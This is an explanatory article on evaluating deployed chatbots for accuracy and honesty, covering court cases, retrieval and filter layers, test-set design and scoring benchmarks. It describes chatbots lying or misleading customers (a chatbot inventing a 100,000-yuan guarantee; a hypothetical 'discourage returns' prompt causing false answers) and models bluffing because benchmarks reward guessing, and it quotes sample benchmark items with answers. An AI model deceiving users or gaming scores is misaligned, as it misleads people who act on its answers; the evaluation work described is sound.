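# Testing deployed chatbots for factual accuracy and honesty

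## Deployed chatbots and what it means for their answers to be true and honest

A deployed chatbot is a conversational AI system that real customers or citizens use, such as a shop's help assistant or a government's guide to its own services. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer makes the model, and an operator uses it to build a service for the public. Testing such a service for factual accuracy means comparing its answers with the facts. Testing it for honesty means checking whether its answers conflict with what it says is true when nothing is at stake, or leave people believing something false. Both matter to operators in practice because people act on the answers, and courts have begun to decide who pays when the answers are wrong.

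*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot's incorrect answer and a sum of under 900 dollars. Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight the day his grandmother died in November 2022. When asked about bereavement fares, the site's chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay. One of its representatives later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

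Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision does not establish whether a language model or an employee wrote the incorrect sentence.

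In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result. The fullest account is Song and Wu (2026), *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a *People's Court Daily* report on what its headline calls China's first tort suit over an AI hallucination. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and the answer included a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and added that the user would receive 100,000 yuan if the content proved wrong. It conceded the error only after Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's own site, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

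The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI has no legal personality and that the company had done nothing to make the promise its own. The court also classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court was satisfied by prominent warnings that answers might be wrong and by evidence that the company had taken the usual technical measures to improve reliability. It added that services in fields such as healthcare would have to meet a higher standard. Liang could not show any loss either, because the court found that the invented campus had not affected any later decision, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. Neither side appealed.

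Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own rules to a customer who then spent money relying on them. The chatbot Liang used misstated a fact about a university its operator did not run, and Liang could not prove any loss. Both decisions depended on whether the operator had taken reasonable care, and neither required a chatbot to be right every time. How far a warning counts as reasonable care remains unsettled. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, and *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts how the court rejected that defence. *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that Google will challenge the judgment.

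### The layers between the model and the answer

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a chatbot on its website. Customers may return any item within 30 days of delivery, except a mattress, which the retailer takes back only in unopened packaging. Until last year the return period was 60 days, and the page with the old rule is still on the retailer's server.

A deployed chatbot has several components that affect how it answers a customer's question. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, lists an input filter, a system prompt, an external knowledge base, the model and an output filter. The interface where the customer types and reads is another. Any of these can cause a false answer, even when the company's policy is sound.

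The model's training data probably didn't include this retailer's policy. The model will still produce a fluent reply about returns, because it was trained on many other shops' policies, and 14 days is as plausible as 30. Such output is usually called hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. The term implies nothing about intent. Developers also make many updates without announcing them, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the model behind the service can change while its name stays the same.

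The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, and users normally do not see it. If the retailer's staff write the 30-day rule into it but forget the exception for mattresses, the chatbot will repeat the rule without the exception. A style instruction such as "answer in one short sentence" can also lead the chatbot to omit exceptions, because it leaves little room for them.

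Services that answer from an organisation's documents commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches the documents for passages relevant to the question and gives the highest-ranked few to the model, which writes its answer from them. In the retailer's case, the search may return the old 60-day page. It may also return only part of the right page, because these systems often split documents into short passages beforehand, and the passage containing the mattress exception may rank too low to be included.

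Filters sometimes remove the wrong things. An input filter that strips out personal details might remove the delivery date along with the customer's name, leaving the model unable to work out whether the 30 days have passed. An output filter for indelicate content might delete a sentence about used mattresses and hygiene but let the rest of the reply through. The interface may also collapse a long answer after three lines and hide the exception. A link to the full policy is a weak remedy, since Air Canada's chatbot supplied one and still misled a customer.

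Testing the language model alone will reveal its guesswork but none of the other faults. Even the guesswork may be a poor guide to the chatbot's accuracy, because a model that knows nothing of the retailer's policy can answer well once retrieval supplies the right page. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) distinguish model audits, which examine the language model itself, from application audits, which examine the finished system and its effects. They audited Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus just by sending it questions, and found that it gave worse replies to questions in minoritised dialects of English, especially when the questions contained typing errors.

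The outer layers seem to matter even when nobody has added any documents. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat page and the API, the interface through which software sends text to a model. They switched off web search and other tools, except for Gemini's search, which could not be switched off, so they instructed the model not to use it. They ran every question five times in fresh chats. Across nine standard sets of test questions, the models scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 89.0% through the API and 80.3% on the chat page, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.3% on both. In a few of the other comparisons,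 scores were higher on the chat page.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat page's behaviour through the API. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly barely changed the accuracy gap, and changing the sampling and reasoning settings had little more effect. They could not confirm that the chat page and the API used exactly the same version of each model, so part of the gap may come from the model rather than the layers around it. This uncertainty makes the gap harder to explain, but it matters much less to someone who wants to know how the chat page performs, because in either case the API score measures a different system.

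*Challenges of Auditing* (Pu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a milder effect on substance. The researchers put 50 patients' questions to two GPT versions through ChatGPT and through the API, three times each, and compared the replies without grading them right or wrong. Length, formatting and the use of follow-up questions differed widely between the routes, but the medical content differed much less. With GPT-5.3, the clinical concepts in replies from different routes overlapped by 0.615 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.653 for repeated replies from the same route. ChatGPT Health, a special mode for health questions, failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions even though the researchers had selected it by hand, and all eight concerned somebody else's health. The similar medical content is some reassurance to anyone who tests through the API, but general medical knowledge comes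 largely from the model. The similarity may not extend to details such as a shop's return policy, which come almost entirely from the layers around the model.

### What can be wrong with an answer about returns

A customer asks a retailer's chatbot how long they have to return a sofa, and it answers 14 days. An answer is factually accurate if what it states agrees with the facts. Here the facts are the retailer's current rules, which give a different period, so the answer is false.

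If the reply is 60 days, and the model took the figure from the old page, the answer is just as false but it is grounded. Groundedness is agreement between an answer and the documents supplied to the model, whether or not those documents are right. The distinction matters when fixing errors, because improving the model won't help a retailer who leaves an obsolete page in the search index. *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, a University of Hong Kong evaluation of 37 Chinese and American models by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, makes the same distinction between factual and faithfulness hallucination. The models were better at staying faithful to the context than at getting facts right, which is encouraging for RAG only to the extent that the documents are correct.

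An answer can also be accurate without being grounded. For example, the search might return a page on cleaning sofas, and the model might still write "30 days", which happens to be right. IMDA warns that correct outputs can hide faults like this, which may later lead to a wrong answer to another question.

An answer can be true but incomplete if it leaves out a condition or exception the user needs to act correctly. Suppose a customer asks about returning "something I bought" and the chatbot replies "yes, within 30 days of delivery". The reply is true and comes from the current page, but it is useless if the customer bought a mattress and has opened the packaging. The same reply would be enough for a lamp, so completeness depends on the question and the questioner as well as on the policy. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority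 (CMA), advises businesses to give people all the information they need for an informed decision, and to avoid misleading customers "both through what they do and do not say". The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes.

The chatbot may instead abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know and giving a telephone number. An abstention states nothing false about returns. It is the right response when the documents do not answer the question, for instance whether a mattress with torn packaging counts as opened, but a poor one when the answer is on the returns page.

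An answer is misleading if it leaves the user with a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a customer says they unwrapped a mattress last week, have slept on it since, and want to return it. The chatbot replies, "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery." That is true, but almost anyone would read it as a yes. Misleading answers are often incomplete, as this one is, though leaving out the mattress rule would not mislead a customer who already knew it. A complete answer can also mislead. If a customer asks on day 25 whether it is too late to return a lamp, the reply "Unfortunately, we cannot refund items after 30 days" leaves out no condition, but "unfortunately" implies that it is too late.

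*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs in any human sense is disputed. The benchmark treats a model's answer as its belief if nothing in the prompt pushes the model towards deception and it answers related questions consistently.

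Suppose the retailer adds "discourage returns" to the system prompt, and the chatbot then tells a customer with a 20-day-old sofa that the return period was 14 days and is over. Asked neutrally, with the same documents but without that instruction, the same chatbot says the period is 30 days, so its first reply was a lie. The neutral test has to include the documents because the model alone has no settled answer about a policy it has never seen. By this standard, nothing in the published accounts shows that Liang's chatbot lied about the campus. It gave the same false answer to a plain question and to a challenge, and no contrary neutral answer is on record.

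### Why accuracy and honesty come apart

An answer is accurate if it matches the world and honest if it matches the model's own neutral answer, so it can be one without the other. The retailer's chatbot with the 60-day page is honest but wrong, because it gives every customer the figure it would give a disinterested questioner. The chatbot instructed to discourage returns is dishonest, because it has the right figure available and states a different one. Deleting the old page would fix only the first problem. Ren and colleagues criticize developers who present accuracy tests as honesty tests, because a model that has only gained knowledge will then appear more honest.

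Under these definitions, a lie can be true. Suppose the old page is still in the index and the system prompt contains the "discourage returns" instruction. The chatbot says 60 days when asked neutrally, but it says 30 to a customer who wants a refund, to put them off. The second answer is a lie because it contradicts the chatbot's own neutral answer and serves to discourage the customer. But 30 days is the retailer's current policy, so anyone who grades the answer against the policy will mark it correct.

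A service can be dishonest even when its model is honest. If the retailer knows that the return period is 30 days but writes "the return period is 14 days" into the system prompt, the model may tell every questioner, neutral or not, that it is 14. The retailer has then deceived its customers, even though the model has not lied.

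## Choosing test questions and fixing the correct answers

An accuracy test needs a list of questions and a reference answer for each one, which the testers fix in advance as correct. If the questions are easier than the ones customers ask, the chatbot will look more accurate than it is. If a reference answer is out of date, a correct reply will count as an error.

### Where the questions come from

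Testers can take questions from the logs of a running service, use a language model to generate them from the operator's documents, or ask people who know the subject to write them.

Logs record what people ask and how they word it, but a service that hasn't launched has no logs, and even a busy one has no record of customers who telephoned instead. Testers also filter the questions they collect. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, collected about a hundred real questions from each of two chatbots at the software company Pegasystems. They report that, for one of the chatbots, a subject expert kept only the relevant and sensible questions, though a public chatbot has to deal with the others too.

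Generated questions take little effort to produce and can cover every page of the operator's documents. But the generator starts from a page containing the answer, so its questions tend to be clear, complete and answerable, which users' questions often are not. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared the two kinds for a student chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology, using 1,851 questions generated with Google's NotebookLM and 322 collected by surveying students before launch. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8; one student wrote only "Timetable?" For 49% of the students' questions, no single page contained the answer, because the questions depended on personal circumstances or live data, or were too ambiguous.

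The chatbot's search put the right page among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, depending on the search method. For the student questions that had a matching page, the figure was 53% to 55%. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have done just as well. The method that scored highest on generated questions was slower than the others and had no advantage on student questions. Students may write more tersely in a survey than they would to a chatbot, as Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge, so the gap could be smaller in live use.

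Van Elburg and colleagues also found that systems scored worse on human questions than on generated ones. The best retrieval settings, such as how many passages to fetch, were mostly the same for both kinds of question, but the best language model often differed. An operator who picks a model using only generated questions may therefore pick the wrong one.

Experts know which rules people get wrong, and the retailer's returns staff would think of the mattress exception. But they know the correct terms, so they may write "unopened packaging" where a customer would write "still in the plastic", and they can only guess how often each question comes up. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a way to expand a set of staff questions. The testing company started with the questions that Singapore Airlines had used to test the assistant on its public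 website. It made variants with synonyms and misspellings and generated further questions with a language model, ending up with 2,800. This method covers misspelled questions better than vague ones, since a misspelled question can still contain every fact the chatbot needs.

Each source of questions covers some of what the others miss, so most operators will want a mixture. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch to use alongside the generated ones. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with extra unusual cases where the risk is higher. Questions written to provoke errors show how a chatbot can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

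### Writing the reference answer

Suppose a customer asks the furniture retailer's chatbot, "can i return the matress i got last week". The question is misspelled, and it omits the fact on which the answer depends, which is whether the customer has opened the packaging. A test item for it might look like this:

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | can i return the matress i got last week |
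| Governing source | The current returns page, not the old 60-day page |
| Correct response | Ask whether the packaging is still unopened, or give both outcomes: yes if it is, within 30 days of delivery; no if it isn't |
| Acceptable variants | "Still sealed" for "unopened"; a correct final date in place of "30 days" |
| Wrong responses | "Yes, within 30 days"; a plain "no"; any mention of 60 days; a telephone number and nothing else |
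| Author and checker | The returns manager; a second member of the returns staff |
| Expiry | The next change of policy, or three months, whichever comes first |
| Harm if wrong | High: the customer may unwrap the mattress and lose the right to return it |

Someone responsible for the policy should write the correct answers, since the people who built the chatbot may make the same mistakes about the policy as the chatbot does. Van Elburg and colleagues had experts edit the chatbots' logged answers into reference answers. That saves time, but an editor who starts from a fluent reply can easily overlook a missing exception.

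The author also has to decide which source to treat as correct, and sometimes what the question means. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes a trial in which testers asked AI models for a country's GDP, thinking it a simple request. They then realised that there are several GDP figures, and settled on the one they considered most standard. A retailer could have the same problem if the return period was 30 days from delivery on its returns page but 30 days from purchase in its terms and conditions. Someone at the company would have to decide which rule applies before anyone could grade the chatbot.

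When a question lacks a necessary fact, the item must allow for more than one good response. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts replies to such questions into three groups: those that ask for clarification, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. For the mattress, either of the first two kinds of reply can be correct, as long as the chatbot states any assumption clearly enough for the customer to see whether it applies. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that clarifying questions can annoy users, so a chatbot shouldn't lose marks for briefly covering two possibilities in one reply. If the chatbot asks a question, the testers need a scripted response ("yes, still in the plastic") and a second reference answer for its next reply.

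Sometimes the correct response is to abstain, as with the torn packaging that the returns page doesn't cover. The reference answer should then require the chatbot to say that the policy doesn't cover this case and pass the customer to a person. A confident "yes" would be wrong even if staff later agreed to take the mattress back, because nothing in the policy supported it.

Reference answers need an expiry date because the facts change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions with time-sensitive answers from five widely used test sets and looked up the current answers online. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched, depending on the set. One set still listed China as the most populous country. On 17% to 24% of these questions, GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the up-to-date answer. These figures are approximate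 because the automatic look-up was itself wrong in roughly one case in ten, by the researchers' check. A shop's rules may change faster than the facts in a general quiz. Answers can also expire because of how a question is worded. Under a 30-day returns policy, for example, a question about an item bought "last week" keeps the same answer whenever testers run it, but the answer for an item bought "on 3 June" changes after 3 July.

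### Sampling by topic and by harm

If the retailer drew its test questions at random from its logs, most would probably be about delivery. Questions about fixing a wardrobe to the wall so that it can't fall on a child would be rare, but a wrong answer could lead to an injury. Testers therefore group questions by topic and by the harm an error would do, then choose them so that high-harm questions make up a larger share of the test than of the logs.

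This distorts the overall result unless the testers correct for it. Suppose 70% of customers' questions concern delivery, 28% returns and 2% safety, and the testers ask 100 questions from each group. The chatbot gets 4 delivery questions wrong, 10 returns questions and 20 safety questions. That makes 34 errors in 300, or 11.3%, but customers don't ask about the three subjects equally often. To estimate the error rate they would meet, the testers multiply each group's error rate by its share of real questions and add the results:

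0.70 × 4% + 0.28 × 10% + 0.02 × 20% = 6.0%

Testers can also do the calculation question by question, weighting each question in inverse proportion to its chance of selection (Horvitz–Thompson weighting). If the three groups have these shares of the logs, one delivery question in the test stands for 35 times as many real questions as one safety question. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses this method to make a test of illicit-activity detection cheaper by keeping every illicit case, sampling the far more numerous harmless ones, and weighting the results.

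The 6.0% is a fair estimate of how often customers get a wrong answer. But one safety answer in five is wrong, and those errors add only 0.4 of a percentage point to the total, so the testers should report each group's rate as well. They could give safety questions extra weight in the total, but the total would then no longer be an error rate.

The shares have to come from logs or a survey, not from generated questions. At the Warsaw faculty, class schedules accounted for 27.0% of students' questions but 8.3% of generated ones. The questions within each group must also resemble the ones people ask. Otherwise, weighting can't turn accuracy on a fixed set of questions into an estimate of accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy in its report AI 800-3.

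### CitizenQuery-UK

In February 2026 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, and its collaborators published a large test of this kind, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers copied the text of 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the British government's website, and gave it to Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model from Alibaba. They told the model to invent a person with details such as age, region and income, write a question that person might ask, and answer it using only the page. To make the questions sound natural, they based the style on posts in online forums, mainly Reddit. The model wrote nine question-and-answer pairs for each page. After cleaning, 22,066 questions with reference answers remained, across 16 subjects from benefits to driving.

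Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice, but these were less than half a percent of the total, so some flawed answers probably remain. According to one sample answer in the paper, HMRC, the tax authority, typically processes a refund within three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" for people who provide bank details. A chatbot could not match this answer and still be coherent, because 10 days is shorter than three weeks.

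The researchers tested 11 models, seven on 7,355 questions and four ChatGPT models on 500. With each question, the models received the invented person's details but not the GOV.UK page. A small classifier first picked out abstentions, which the researchers counted separately. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the 11 models tested, then split each remaining answer into single claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer.

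The factuality score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the reference supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, capped at 1. The score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the reference contains 8 facts and a model makes 12 claims, 6 of them supported. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. Verbosity is the number of claims minus the number of reference facts, which is 4 in this example. True claims that the reference doesn't support lower the score. Two supported claims can also restate the same fact, so full recall doesn't prove that an answer included every reference fact.

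The researchers ran the test twice, the second time with three sample questions and answers for the models to imitate:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Abstained | Extra claims | Mean score with samples | Extra claims with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.63 | 0.863 | 15.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.16% | 6.68 | 0.840 | 5.72 |
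| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.71% | 8.39 | 0.797 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.00% | 6.62 | 0.860 | 7.31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.40 | 0.803 | 4.77 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.17 | 0.820 | 12.48 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.20% | 14.01 | 0.780 | 15.11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.22% | 11.78 | 0.754 | 10.24 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.60% | 7.50 | 0.800 | 7.66 |
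| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.40% | 8.45 | 0.797 | 8.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 5.69 | 0.799 | 7.54 |

Every model's mean score is lower than its median because a minority of very bad answers pulls the mean down. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored above 0.95, but the published spread of its scores implies that the worst quarter averaged less than 0.5. In examples from the Open Data Institute, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, and Qwen3 32B gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines the deadline. Users can't tell such answers from good ones, since the models almost never abstained. Only Kimi K2's abstention rate clearly exceeded the classifier's error rate of about one in 150.

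The ODI also reported that accuracy fell when researchers forced models to be more concise, but its experiment can't show that brevity caused the errors. In the second run, the researchers supplied the three samples rather than telling the models to be brief, and the samples may have changed more than length. Six models then made fewer claims. Five of them scored lower, by between 0.006 and 0.045, while ChatGPT 5.2 scored slightly higher. Of the five models that made more claims, four improved and o3 got worse, so length and score mostly moved together. An operator who wants short answers should test the effect of an instruction to be brief on its own service.

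The averages don't estimate how often the British public would get a wrong answer. The number of questions on each subject depends on how many GOV.UK pages cover it, not how many people ask about it. The generator's instructions required questions about definite information, and the researchers adjusted those instructions so that reference answers wouldn't refer people elsewhere unnecessarily. The set is therefore a weak test of whether a model asks for a missing fact or abstains when the guidance doesn't contain the answer. The invented person's details also gave the models facts, such as the region, that real users often leave out.

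The study tested models without an operator's document search, filters or interface, so its results can't replace a test of GOV.UK Chat, the government's own chatbot. Majithia and colleagues also expect policy changes to make the reference answers out of date almost immediately, and plan regular updates.

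## Factual-accuracy benchmarks and how they score

CitizenQuery-UK is one of many public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. Developers and independent testers run them on new models and publish the results, so a benchmark score is often the first evidence an operator sees about a model's accuracy. To interpret the score, the operator needs to know how the benchmark's makers chose the questions, what the model could look up, and how they scored "I don't know".

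### Recall without documents

Some benchmarks consist of short factual questions and give the model nothing to consult, so they measure what it remembers from training. An early one was TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. One of its questions is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and "arthritis" is a wrong answer. Models of the time often failed because they had learned the misconceptions from people's writing.

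Developers have since removed much of this problem through training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions among the errors that decrease in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's replies. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts TruthfulQA among the older benchmarks that are now saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the results to distinguish them. Even so, GPT 5.3 Instant's weaker score in Wang and colleagues' test of chat pages suggests that some deployed systems still have trouble with the questions.

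*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a harder set made by OpenAI. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two people disagreed. A third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the researchers used the results to estimate that about 3% of the set was faulty, mostly because a question was ambiguous or good sources conflicted.

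A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and grades it correct, wrong or not attempted. If C, W and A are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and N is their total, the two basic scores are:

accuracy = C ÷ N

accuracy on attempted questions = C ÷ (C + W)

A model's accuracy on all questions can differ greatly from its accuracy on the questions it attempts. Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions and tested 13 models on them. GPT-5 answered 50.9% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of them. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 scored 53.8% and Claude Opus 4 scored 54.1%.

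Haas and colleagues cut the set for several reasons. For instance, it contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and some of its reference answers were wrong. They also added acceptable ranges to numerical answers, so a model asked for the longitude of Lilongwe gets credit for anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022.

Both versions of SimpleQA combine the two scores into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which simplifies to 2C ÷ (N + C + W). Wei and colleagues warn that this still encourages guessing. One more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 50% therefore gains on average from any guess that is more than 25% likely to be right.

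In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models have come out since, so the top score is probably higher now. These scores are for models without search. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools got nearly every question right, so the benchmark is of little use for testing a chatbot that can look things up.

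### Why a penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If the score is plain accuracy, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so the model should guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response when a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that training models to do well on such tests produces models that bluff, as students do in exams.

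Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p − t. The expected score is therefore above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 0.9 gives 9. A threshold of 0 gives no penalty, which makes the rule the same as plain accuracy.

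For a whole test with a penalty of k points per wrong answer, the average score is:

penalised score = (C − k × W) ÷ N

Two hypothetical models, A and B, have the same factual knowledge. On a test of 100 questions, both answer the same 60, and each gets 56 right and 4 wrong. Model A guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 right and 36 wrong, while Model B abstains on them.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
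|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong, abstained | 60, 40, 0 | 56, 4, 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 56% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 93.3% |
| F-score | 60% | 70% |
| Penalised score, 1 point per error | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Penalised score, 9 points per error | −3.00 | 0.20 |

Model A has higher accuracy because it guessed 4 answers correctly, but its guessing also added 36 errors. Since only 10% of its guesses were right, Model B scores higher at any threshold above 0.1, which corresponds to a penalty of one ninth of a point per error. If these were answers to customers about returning furniture, Model A would have helped 4 more customers and misled 36 more.

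The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark, because harm varies with the application and its users, but an operator testing one service can try it. The operator can also penalize abstention, since telling users to call when the chatbot could have answered wastes people's time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, a half-point penalty for abstaining lowers the confidence needed to justify answering from 90% to 85%.

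The scheme also depends on how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the more confident answers were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their chances of being right. A model told to answer only when it is 90% sure may therefore answer when its real chance of being right is much lower.

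Epoch AI, a research group, instead encourages models to guess. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, since August 2026 its testers have told models that the exercise is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so their accuracy partly reflected how willing they were to guess. With it, the models that Epoch retested declined to answer under 1% of the questions on average, down from 15%. This is a reasonable way to compare what models know, but it is less useful to an operator whose customers will act on the answers, because it removes the abstentions that might have protected those customers.

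### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark around a penalty of this kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language-model system wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models answer without tools or documents, under instructions that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly.

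One question concerns the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 is partially correct because it lacks the required precision, and 28.0 is wrong. If P is the number of partially correct answers, which here count towards the total N, the main score and a second measure called the hallucination rate are:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (C − W) ÷ N

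hallucination rate = W ÷ (P + W + A)

The index runs from −100 to 100. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of all answers that are wrong.

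In the first results, from November 2025, the penalty put Claude 4.1 Opus above GPT-5, although GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means it got about 49% of all questions wrong, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and only about 31% wrong, and its index of 4.8 was the highest. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, so the index needs to be read alongside accuracy.

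Scores have risen quickly. Earlier in 2026, the best accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded was 57%, by GPT-5.5. In October it launched version 1.1 of the benchmark, without the questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting ranks first in the latest results on the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67.

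Those two figures imply that Claude Fable 5.2 got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Its lead therefore comes mainly from answering more questions correctly, not from abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had a hallucination rate of only 4%. But a low rate isn't enough on its own, because a model can reach 0% by always abstaining. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

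### Answering from documents or a search

A customer-service chatbot usually has documents to consult, so the most relevant benchmarks also supply documents. Google's FACTS Benchmark Suite has four parts, and its overall score is the average accuracy across them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results in December 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with 68.8%.

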